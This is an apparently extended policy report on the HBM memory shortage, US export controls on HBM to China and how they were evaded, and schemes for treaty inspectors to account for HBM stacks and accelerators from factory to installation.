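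### The shortage

SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 because advanced manufacturing processes are getting harder to introduce and new plants take years to build (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). HBM also takes more production resources than ordinary memory, and the company now makes more of it, so a new plant adds less to supply than it once did.

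SK hynix describes its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, including demand it is still negotiating. Its signed agreements cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. The agreements are with 14 customers, usually for five years, with an agreed price range and deposits that discourage customers from backing out.

SK Hynix's forecast isn't neutral, because the company benefits when customers believe they must sign contracts early. Its building plans are more cautious than its forecast. It is bringing forward construction of new plants at Yongin and Cheongju, but it will open their clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, Intel's chief executive has predicted no relief until 2028, which is two years earlier than SK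 Hynix's date.

Several expansions should increase supply before then:

- SK Hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and its first Yongin plant should start adding output in 2027.
- SK Hynix is also ordering more equipment for P&T6, an old Cheongju plant that it is converting to stack and test HBM. 권 (2026), in *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다*, cites an industry source who expects it to add more than 20,000 wafers a month at full operation.
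- Micron is building two plants in Idaho, which won't open before 2027. It currently makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States.
- SK Hynix plans to stack HBM in West Lafayette, Indiana, from the second half of 2028, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces Preliminary Terms with SK hynix*.

If a wafer yields about 500 memory dies, a single plant processing 20,000 wafers a month could make about 830,000 12-layer stacks a month. Before losses, that is enough for roughly 100,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs, more than the 72,000 GPUs in the thousand racks Nvidia was recently shipping each month.

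### Prices for 2027

TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise by 121% in 2027, from about $14 to $31 per gigabyte. It forecasts $18 to $20 for HBM3E, $24 to $40 for HBM4 and more than $40 for HBM4E.

SK Hynix has finished negotiating its 2027 volumes and prices but hasn't published them. The investment bank Cantor heard at an industry conference in August that SK Hynix would charge Nvidia $32 per gigabyte for HBM4, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40 (박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). At Nvidia's price, the 288 GB in a Rubin would cost about $9,200. Son later put the prices in some of SK Hynix's contracts closer to $25 per gigabyte, and Samsung's prices at $32 to almost $40.

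Much of the increase is due to ordinary DRAM, which comes from the same factories and has become so profitable that makers want more money to produce HBM instead. DRAM sales reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). If Micron kept its 18% share of the HBM market, Bernstein's estimates imply HBM sales of about $20 billion, only a tenth of the total. HBM made up 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in late 2024 but only about 14% in the third quarter of 2026.

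Han (2026) reports in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that HBM4 also costs more to make and that long-term agreements reserve a growing share of DRAM capacity. Phone and computer makers are affected too. CSIS cites estimates that data centres will take 50% to 70% of all memory chips made in 2026.

### Which part limits the number of accelerators

Memory is probably the main limit on accelerator production now, but in late 2024 and early 2025 the tightest constraint was packaging. At that time, the four American designers used 98% to 99% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity within a year from about 39,000 to about 66,000 wafers a month, and the designers' share fell to around 85%.

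HBM became scarcer over the same period. Blackwell accelerators carried much more of it, and American demand grew faster than Chinese purchases fell under the December 2024 export controls. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using almost all the supply. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the HBM bottleneck to continue through 2027 and reports that some customers have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

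Nvidia's interest in 8-layer stacks also suggests that memory is the bottleneck, since SK Hynix says customers want them to build more accelerators from a limited supply of HBM. Rising memory prices are another reason for that interest, though, so it doesn't prove that logic and packaging are plentiful.

Logic wafers have been easier to obtain because most of them go into phones, computers and other products. The four designers took only 10% to 12% of the advanced supply in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates, and could get more by outbidding other buyers. Getting more is becoming harder as Rubin moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Son said in October that TSMC could no longer handle all its orders and that some were going to Intel and Samsung.

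## What export controls on HBM have shown

The United States began restricting sales of HBM to China in December 2024, the only real test so far of limiting AI hardware by restricting its memory. Two years later, Chinese accelerator makers are short of HBM and have raised their prices. China's largest memory maker is preparing to produce HBM on a line where as few as one in five stacks works. But Chinese companies bought 11 to 13 million stacks before the ban took effect, enough for roughly 1.5 million accelerators.

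### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, set out its HBM controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule classifies memory by bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. Sending China a stack with more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre requires a licence, and every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that. The rule covers any DRAM above that threshold, whether or not it follows JEDEC's HBM standard, so a maker can't avoid it by changing the design slightly and calling it something else. The bureau chose density because designers could get round a limit on total bandwidth by using more, smaller stacks.

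The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* estimates bandwidth densities by assuming that a stack covers 100 to 125 square millimetres. On that assumption, HBM2, which dates from 2016, provides about 3.1 GB/s/mm², its successor HBM2E provides 3.7 to 4.6, and the HBM3E in Nvidia's B300 provides 8 to 10.

The threshold limits speed but not capacity. A stack of that size could move 200 to 250 GB/s and stay under it. Eight such stacks would together match the 1.6 to 2 TB/s memory bandwidth of Nvidia's A100. Nobody was making stacks like this when the rule came out, and other US rules on end users might still block a sale.

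An exception lets companies based in the United States or certain allied countries ship slower HBM, below 3.3 GB/s/mm², to packaging plants in China. The designer of the final chip must buy the memory directly, without a distributor, and the chip must stay below the US limits for AI processors. A Chinese-owned plant must send the finished chips back to the exporter, which counts the stacks in them. If more than 1% are missing, the exporter must stop supplying that plant and that designer until it finds an explanation, and must report the loss within 60 days if it can't. An exporter could send 100,000 stacks and get back 99,000 without having to do either. The missing 1,000 stacks would be enough for 125 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight each.

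Under the rule's text, the licence requirement starts at 2 and the exception has a ceiling of 3.3, though CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes 3.3 as the point where the country-wide ban begins. The practical result is much the same, because HBM2 can still reach China under close checks, and the bureau presumes it will refuse Chinese buyers a licence for anything newer.

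### Korean makers and finished accelerators

Samsung was China's main supplier of HBM, so a ban on American exports alone would have done little. The United States reached Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Both companies use American machines in their factories. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that adding HBM to the list of controlled products brought foreign-made stacks under an existing version of the rule. The controls also apply to Chinese companies abroad, so Huawei can't legally buy advanced HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam.

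The rule excludes HBM that shares a package with a logic die if the package's main function is processing. The bureau reasoned that its existing controls on accelerators were enough for such packages. But those controls depend on the processor's speed, so a package with a lot of HBM and a weak processor could escape both the rule and the accelerator controls.

### Stockpiling before the ban

The bureau published the rule on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. US officials had been hinting at such a rule for nine months before it was published. In AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), Grunewald and Akula report that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung during those nine months, and that Huawei and other Chinese companies bought 7 million more in the last month before the deadline. Those 7 million stacks were probably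 worth over $1 billion, more than 5% of the HBM sold worldwide that year.

Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* gives a lower total of about 11.4 million stacks, an estimate from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The two estimates differ by 1.6 million stacks, enough for 200,000 Ascend 910Cs.

In December 2024, Wang estimated in *Export Controls and HBM* that Chinese AI chips accounted for about 1% of the world's HBM consumption, but also wrote that China provided 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue. Stockpiling probably explains much of the gap, since stockpiled HBM counts as sold but has not yet been used in an accelerator. An estimate of China's HBM based on the accelerators it was making would have missed most of what it owned.

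### Memory recovered from other chips

Some suppliers exploited the exclusion for packaged memory almost immediately. Grunewald and Akula describe reports that several Taiwanese companies attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025. The packages appeared to comply with the rule, but buyers in China could easily remove the memory.

Because the companies' revenues have returned to normal, SemiAnalysis believes this trade has stopped. The revenues are reasonable evidence about those companies but not about others. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in October that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly looking for HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. Neither source estimates how many stacks get past the controls.

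Enforcement has been limited. In February 2026, fourteen months after the rule, Grunewald and Akula were still calling for an investigation into whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken it. They say the bureau is short of resources and support a request to raise its budget by 60%, to $303 million. According to CSIS, the bureau has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

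The best-documented evasion involves logic dies. The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports SemiAnalysis's finding that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, although US rules had restricted TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In January 2025 the bureau added 16 companies, 14 in China and 2 in Singapore, to its Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods. It also tightened the checks that chip factories make on their customers.

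### Permitted sales of the H200

China can also get HBM legally by buying finished accelerators that contain it, if the US government allows their sale. By February 2026 the Trump administration had decided to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. One aim, according to Grunewald and Akula, was to draw customers away from Huawei.

Every 100,000 H200s would bring about 14 million GB of HBM3E into China, as much memory as 110,000 Ascend 910Cs hold. The H200's memory is also considerably faster. Buyers wouldn't need to remove it from the H200, which is a faster processor than the 910C. A ban on separate HBM stacks therefore limits how many accelerators China can make, but not how much HBM it can have.

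### Gaps in the controls on equipment

The same rule restricts the machines that make HBM, including those that etch the deep, narrow holes for through-silicon vias and those that thin the back of the wafer to expose the vias. It also extends American authority to foreign-made machines that contain even one chip produced with American technology, which in practice includes nearly all of them.

Grunewald and Akula find several gaps in this part of the rule:

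- It exempts companies from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls of their own. Under informal agreements, Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China older lithography machines, the tools that print circuits. Chinese factories can make finer circuits with them by printing each layer in several passes, at the cost of speed and more defects.
- It doesn't cover machines for hybrid bonding, which joins layers directly and makes stacks thinner. Makers will probably need it for future generations of HBM.
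- Chinese companies had time to stockpile equipment as well as memory. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, probably has enough to keep making HBM through 2026 or 2027.
- The bureau left CXMT off the Entity List.

Grunewald and Akula attribute the decision not to list CXMT to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that gets 45% of its revenue from China. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* offers another explanation, that the bureau expected the equipment controls to hold CXMT back without a listing. The bureau did list XMC, a smaller company that was developing HBM with Huawei.

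To close the gaps, Grunewald and Akula want the United States to add CXMT to the Entity List, restrict hybrid bonding tools and press the Netherlands to stop servicing lithography machines already in China. They also want it to give as little notice as possible of future controls. In November 2025, however, as part of trade talks with China, the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

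### Whether the controls speed up Chinese production

Rhodium Group argues that US controls have so far accelerated China's campaign to make its own chips. The combined sales of China's five largest toolmakers grew at a yearly rate of at least 30% in each of the nine quarters before the HBM rule. Chinese factories also rushed to buy advanced foreign machines. The average price of the lithography systems China imported more than tripled between early 2022 and early 2024, mainly because China was buying more advanced models. The world average for comparable machines rose by about 20% over the same period.

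These figures come from the earlier controls on logic chips and equipment, so they show only what might happen with HBM. Wang thinks China fell behind in HBM more because of underinvestment than export controls. Until the AI boom, HBM looked like a small market, and even Samsung disbanded its HBM team in 2019. The boom would have given Chinese companies a reason to invest even without the controls. CXMT was already making HBM2 when the ban came, and according to Reuters it began work on HBM3E as early as 2024.

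The ban has given CXMT customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. Its HBM3E performs worse than foreign equivalents and will probably cost more, but Chinese chip designers want it because they can't get enough of anything better. Controls can reduce China's supply for several years and still leave it with a larger HBM industry afterwards.

### Chinese HBM in late 2026

| Memory | Maker | Latest reported state |
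|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | CXMT | In production since about 2024 |
| HBM3 | CXMT | Samples with customers since 2025, conflicting reports on volume production |
| HBM3E | CXMT | Samples with customers, limited production due by the end of 2026 |
| HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0 | Designed by Huawei, manufacturer unclear | Planned for the Ascend 950 series |

In October, two people familiar with CXMT's plans told Reuters that 20% to 30% of its HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT would have to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks as SK Hynix to get the same number of usable ones. One of the two people said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation, in tests. CXMT has sent customers a second version with changes meant to improve yield.

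According to The Investor, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Beijing company Cambricon are testing samples of CXMT's HBM and could use the memory in products in 2027, when CXMT plans to expand production. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had already reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities, and the stacks it described may have been these samples.

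Reports disagree on when CXMT will mass-produce HBM3. DIGITIMES reported in October 2025 that CXMT had sent samples to Huawei ahead of large-scale production in 2026. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, citing the Korean newspaper ET News, reports that CXMT will mass-produce 8-layer HBM3 in 2026 and 12-layer stacks in 2027, with about 20% of its DRAM output moving to HBM. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, citing ZDNet Korea, reports that CXMT's HBM3 is still in testing and that mass production in 2026 is unlikely.

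Taller stacks could be hard to make at CXMT's current yields. If a 25% yield applied to 8-layer stacks and every failure came from bonding, each bond would succeed about 84% of the time. At that rate, only about one in eight 12-layer stacks would work. Some of the failures must come from other steps, so the real drop in yield would be smaller.

CXMT, which had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, has plenty of ordinary memory production to convert to HBM. Chinese companies are also developing tools for assembling HBM stacks. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* names Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason.

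Grunewald and Akula think CXMT might make most of Huawei's own memory, or Huawei might make it with partners. If CXMT makes it, Huawei's memory would compete with CXMT's HBM for the same production lines, so it wouldn't be a separate source of supply.

In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula guessed that China would make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for 600,000 accelerators with performance similar to an H100. They assume eight dies per accelerator and a 70% success rate in packaging. These figures give 600,000 only if "die" means a complete stack. If the 7 million were single layers of memory, they would equip fewer than 80,000 accelerators. Grunewald and Akula call the estimate highly uncertain, and later reports of poor yields and delays suggest it was much too high.

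### How far memory limits Chinese accelerators

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) finds that HBM limits Huawei's production more than logic dies do, though the stockpiles of the two were almost evenly matched. The table shows how many Ascend 910Cs each stockpile could supply, at two logic dies and eight HBM stacks per chip, ignoring packaging losses.

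| Stockpile | Quantity | Ascend 910Cs it could equip |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies from TSMC, SemiAnalysis estimate | 2.9 million | 1.45 million |
| Stacks from Samsung, SemiAnalysis estimate | 11.4 million | 1.43 million |
| Stacks from Samsung, Grunewald and Akula's estimate | 13 million | 1.63 million |

Memory became the tighter limit because China can replace the logic dies more easily than HBM. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, already makes Ascend dies. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's own factories to rival SMIC's capacity by 2026. But no Chinese company could yet replace Samsung's HBM.

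SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 but only about 300,000 in 2026, unless smuggling or CXMT provided more HBM. Events since then are consistent with a serious memory shortage but don't confirm the estimate. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese companies had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%, as the cost of memory made it harder for them to increase production.

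Epoch AI also considers HBM the binding limit on Huawei in the near term. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled HBM and slower kinds of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. Huawei's chips are also slower than Nvidia's, so more memory wouldn't close the gap completely. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 as Chinese production grows.

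Even SemiAnalysis's low forecast of 300,000 910Cs in a year, equivalent to about 240,000 H100s, leaves China with a lot of computing power by the standards of a treaty. At the 34% utilisation that the Shenzhen engineers reached on this hardware, about 27,000 910Cs could train Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days, so one year's output could support eleven such runs at once. Controls that cut a country's chip production by more than half can badly hurt its AI industry and still leave it able to carry out training runs of that size.

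### Lessons for a treaty

A treaty would give buyers much more warning than the US rule did. With nine months of hints and one month of notice, Chinese companies bought about two years' supply for Huawei, and treaty negotiations could last far longer. Stacks are also very easy to store, since all 13 million would fill about one cubic metre without protective packaging. Inspectors who began counting at the factory on the day a treaty took effect would miss everything bought earlier, so they would need a declaration of existing stockpiles and some way to check it, such as the makers' past sales records.

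The loosely attached memory from Taiwan is a reason to count HBM inside finished packages too, as MIRI's proposed limit on total memory would.

Bandwidth density could also help with MIRI's problem of deciding which memory to count. A threshold of 2 GB/s/mm² would separate HBM from ordinary DRAM without relying on product names, and would probably exempt the large desktop computers that a limit on all accelerator memory might cover. But a state could fill a site with large, slow stacks if density were the only threshold.

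In its next rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that customers could misstate a chip's performance and that the factory often couldn't tell, because contracts may prevent it from studying the design. The bureau therefore turned to features that factories and packaging companies can check themselves, such as the manufacturing process, the number of transistors, and whether the package contains HBM. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a chip can pass one of the tests if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the limit is higher for chips without HBM, starting at 35 billion.

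Other parts of the experience depend on the controls being designed to deny HBM to China. China never agreed to them, so its companies had strong reasons to evade them and its government had no reason to help enforce them. A government that had signed a treaty might still cheat, but it would have to hide this from inspectors it had agreed to admit. The treaty would also apply to the United States, whose companies buy far more HBM than Chinese companies do. And if Chinese companies could buy foreign HBM for monitored sites, they would have less need to develop their own supply.

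The controls also provide almost no evidence about how well inspectors could count HBM, because nobody from the US government inspects CXMT's factories. The public figures for CXMT's yields come from unnamed sources, and estimates of China's stockpile differ by more than a million stacks. The rule's closest equivalent to an inspection is the exporter's count of stacks returning from a packaging plant. That count applies only to the slowest HBM and relies on the exporter to report its own losses.

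## Counting HBM from the factory to the finished accelerator

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of the factories that make HBM as well as those that make logic dies, but it leaves the methods to an unwritten annex. For a count to be useful, inspectors would have to track each stack from the memory factory to a finished accelerator and confirm how many failed on the way. If manufacturers made 10 million accelerators in a year and inspectors lost track of 1% of the HBM, the missing stacks could equip another 100,000 accelerators.

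### What Article VI requires

The goal of Article VI of the draft is to track every new AI chip from fabrication until its owner installs it in a declared facility. The production steps it lists are making HBM, making logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that inspectors can't track would have to stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body accepted its arrangements.

Member countries could normally sell chips to one another, as long as the technical body tracked the sales. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need the executive council's unanimous approval, because a country could build up its factories as a member and then leave. Sales of chips or equipment to non-members would normally be refused.

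In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest starting with HBM production, logic fabrication and the steps that follow, along with key inputs such as the most advanced lithography machines. They also write that inspectors can't easily judge what a chip does from the outside, but that a large amount of HBM would help them tell a current AI chip from, say, a phone processor. That test would miss chips without HBM, such as Nvidia's Groq 3, and Scher and colleagues expect the identifying features to change as chip designs change.

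Other proposals are similarly general. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls for registries of critical components and of chipmakers' output and sales, along with chain-of-custody records for finished chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip from fabrication to installation and, in the worst case, halting production. They consider this feasible because few plants are involved.

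### A possible scheme

The scheme below is a construction from these proposals and the way factories make HBM, not something any of the proposals sets out. It uses material accounting, which means checking that what leaves one stage of production matches what arrives at the next, less declared losses. For each plant and period, inspectors would calculate

unexplained stacks = opening stock + stacks made or received − stacks shipped − confirmed scrap − closing stock.

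1. The memory maker declares every wafer that goes through the machines for through-silicon vias, a step that ordinary DRAM skips.
2. The stacking plant declares how many memory dies and base dies it receives, how many stacks it starts, and how many pass or fail. Inspectors hold the failed stacks until they see them destroyed.
3. The maker gives each good stack a serial number, stored electronically in the base die, and registers it along with the stack's capacity and number of layers.
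4. Stacks travel in sealed containers. The packaging plant checks the seals and serial numbers when they arrive.
5. The packaging plant records which stacks and logic dies go into each package, and hands over the packages that fail.
6. The register links each finished accelerator to its stacks. From then on, inspectors follow the accelerator.

The last step would connect to the chip lists that governments must keep under Article V, which include serial numbers where available. The technical body must also approve each transfer, and inspectors may watch it. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from it without permission. The scheme treats failed stacks the same way, since a stack that a maker rejects for being too slow can still store data.

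Matching stacks to individual accelerators is safer than working backwards from sales, because the number of stacks per accelerator ranges from six in an H200 to twelve in an MI455X, and an inspector who assumed the wrong number could be off by half.

Inspectors could check some declarations against another company's records. TSMC makes the base dies for SK Hynix's HBM4, and every stack needs one, so TSMC's shipments limit how many HBM4 stacks SK Hynix could have started. Samsung makes its own base dies, so this check wouldn't work for Samsung.

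Serial numbers alone wouldn't stop a maker from keeping a good stack and shipping a failed one under the good one's number. The packaging plant might notice only a slightly higher failure rate, so inspectors would have to test a sample of each delivery.

HBM makers keep their yields secret and might object that the scheme would reveal them to inspectors, who could come from countries with rival producers. Starting the count at finished stacks would protect the yield figures, but a maker could then report good stacks as failures and keep them.

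### A year with 10 million accelerators

Ten million accelerators a year is a realistic number. The sales table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* adds up to about 7.7 million for the first three quarters of 2025, although many of those had fewer than eight stacks.

At eight stacks each, the year's output of 10 million accelerators contains 80 million stacks. An unexplained 1% is 800,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 accelerators. An unexplained 1% of logic dies would also be enough for 100,000 accelerators, since at two dies each, the year's output contains 20 million dies, and 1% of them is 200,000.

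If the accelerators were Rubins, 100,000 of them could train more than 20 models like Llama 3.1 405B at once, each in 60 days. Detecting a single secret site would take a much more accurate count.

| Hidden computing power | Rubins | HBM stacks | Share of the year's 80 million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 accelerators | 100,000 | 800,000 | 1% |
| A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents | 2,500 | 20,000 | 0.025% |
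| Enough to train Kimi K2 in 60 days | 370 | 2,960 | 0.004% |
| The smallest cluster of Rubins over the treaty's limit | 4 | 32 | 0.00004% |

Normal manufacturing losses are far larger than most of these amounts. If 97% of packages survive, which is within the range Epoch AI gives for mature packaging, manufacturers have to start 10.3 million packages to finish 10 million. The failed packages contain about 2.5 million stacks, three times the unexplained 1%.

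Other stacks fail before packaging. Reuters' sources put SK Hynix's HBM3E yield at about 70%, and Epoch AI gives 50% to 85% for advanced logic dies. The next table uses a 70% yield for both and shows how much output a plant could hide by underreporting its yield by one percentage point.

| Stage | Items started | Items that fail | Items hidden by one point | Accelerators they could equip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
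| HBM stacks | 118 million | 35 million | 1.18 million | 147,000 |
| Logic dies | 29 million | 8.8 million | 295,000 | 147,000 |
| Finished packages | 10.3 million | 309,000 | 103,000 | 103,000 |

The first two rows match because the example assumes equal yields. If only half of the logic dies worked, one point would hide enough dies for 206,000 accelerators, compared with 121,000 if 85% worked. The accuracy of a count therefore depends more on the scrap records than on which part inspectors count.

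Packages need the closest attention because a plant could report a good package as failed and keep a working accelerator. Someone who hid only HBM stacks would still need logic dies, and someone who hid only logic dies would still need stacks.

A plant would have a harder time misreporting its yield if it had to hand over every failed stack. In this example, inspectors would receive almost 100,000 failed stacks a day and could test only a sample to confirm the failures.

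### Stacks between the factory and the customer

To compare a year's HBM sales with a year's accelerator sales, inspectors would also have to count the stock at every plant on the same day, because packaging, assembly and testing take about eight weeks. With 80 million stacks a year, about 12 million would be at that stage at any time, 15 times the unexplained 1%. When production is growing, more stacks enter this stage than leave it, so the sales figures alone would show a gap even if nobody had diverted anything.

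Companies also hold large stocks of HBM. Nvidia probably held $1.4 billion of unattached HBM in January 2026, which at $14 to $20 per gigabyte would be enough for roughly 240,000 to 350,000 B300s. Epoch AI also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. At six stacks each, they contained about 4.2 million stacks.

### Comparison with missile and nuclear inspections

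Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent for monitoring factories. For thirteen years, it let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of plants that had made the banned missiles. The inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry such a missile, and X-ray some of those vehicles.

Gate checks would work much less well for HBM because the stacks are so small. Each is about 11 millimetres square and less than a millimetre thick. Without packaging, 800,000 of them would take up about 75 litres, the capacity of a large rucksack. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents built with Rubins would contain 20,000 stacks, which would take up less than two litres.

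The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, is a closer model. It monitors more than 700 facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, more than 23,000 seals, and about 400 radiation and other sensors. HBM gives off no radiation, so inspectors tracking it would depend more heavily on seals, cameras and records.

The agency also publishes advice on designing plants that are easy to inspect. Memory makers could follow the same approach at the plants they are now building or planning in South Korea and the United States, for example by sending all scrap through one room. Changing an existing plant in this way would probably disrupt production more.

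### Accelerators already sold

A count at the factory would miss accelerators sold before the agreement. Scher and Thiergart would first locate these chips through declarations and inspections, then use cameras or other means to make sure they stayed there.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. These figures compare chips by their 8-bit speed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese companies together have just over 5% of the world total.

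The 4.5 million units without a known corporate owner in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten use would take more work to trace. About 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the units as chips, but their total of 20.2 million matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents. An inspector who knows the owner may still not know where the hardware is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings.

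If Koopmanschap and Barten are counting in H100-equivalents, the roughly one million they expect to stay untraced have as much computing power as 250,000 Rubins. In the example above, unexplained 1% gaps would add up to that many Rubins in two and a half years. That much computing power would be enough for more than 50 simultaneous 60-day training runs of Llama 3.1 405B.

Epoch AI's estimates are also too rough to serve as an opening balance. Epoch AI says most of its 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span a factor of about two, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. Its ownership figures leave out unsold stock and smuggled chips. It cites a very uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. Inspectors would need to get shipping records from the manufacturers and then visit the chips' owners.

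According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held through 2026, manufacturers would sell about 33 million H100-equivalents that year, more than in all previous years combined. Verifiers would therefore have to find more than twice as much hardware if an agreement began at the end of 2026 instead of 2025.

Article VI would let the executive council cap annual chip production. If 1% of production went unexplained, a cap of 1 million accelerators would reduce that gap to 10,000 accelerators. The cap would also mean that older, less well-documented hardware remained a large share of the total for longer.

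### Stacks already in storage

Loose HBM would need an opening declaration too. Inspectors could compare that declaration with the memory makers' past sales and the number of accelerators each customer built.

This check would be less accurate than the count of new production, because most of the scrap from earlier years is gone and nobody can confirm how much there was. HBM sales in 2025 were roughly 50 to 100 million stacks. A 1% error in that year's records alone would be 500,000 to 1 million stacks, enough for about 60,000 to 125,000 accelerators.

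Stored stacks become less useful with time. HBM4 has twice as many data lines as earlier generations, so an older stack can't directly replace an HBM4 stack. A state with a hidden stockpile would also need logic dies designed for the generation of memory it had stored.

### Undeclared plants

Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to be feasible today, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. Hiding an HBM line inside a declared DRAM factory may be easier, since the factory already makes the memory dies and would mainly need extra machines to make the vias and stack the dies.

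Such a line could be quite small. At about 500 dies per wafer, 500 wafers a month would make nearly 21,000 12-layer stacks before losses, enough for 2,600 Rubins, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At a 25% yield, which is in the range reported for CXMT, the line would need about four months to make that many good stacks. Inspectors might find it by tracking sales of the machines, which Article VI would restrict, but CXMT has already stockpiled equipment.

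Access to declared plants wouldn't rule out a hidden one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for data centres, between checking declared activity and checking that nobody has hidden chips. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could help with both, and with uncovering a secret memory line, which would need experienced engineers. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of all three unclear. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

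## HBM compared with logic chips as a point of control

Inspectors could apply the same accounting to logic dies as to HBM. HBM is more useful to count at declared factories, because almost all of it goes into AI hardware, while most advanced logic goes into phones, computers and other products. Restrictions would work better on logic, which is harder to make from scratch in secret and harder to do without. If inspectors could watch only one kind of plant, they would probably learn the most at packaging plants, which combine logic dies with HBM.

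### Number of makers and plants

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to compare steps in the supply chain. The index adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and three equal companies score 3,333. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce that score.

| Step | Largest share | Score | Equal-sized companies |
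|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | about 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| CoWoS packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Leading-edge logic | 92% (all plants in Taiwan) | – | – |

TSMC dominates logic, with the vast majority of the world's capacity for 3-nanometre chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. HBM has become less concentrated since the 2025 figures in the table. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports shares of 50%, 33% and 18% for the second quarter of 2026, which lower the score to about 3,900. The investment bank UBS forecasts that Samsung will have 41% of shipments in 2027 and SK Hynix 39%, 권 reports. If Micron had the rest, the score would be about 3,600, near the minimum for three companies.

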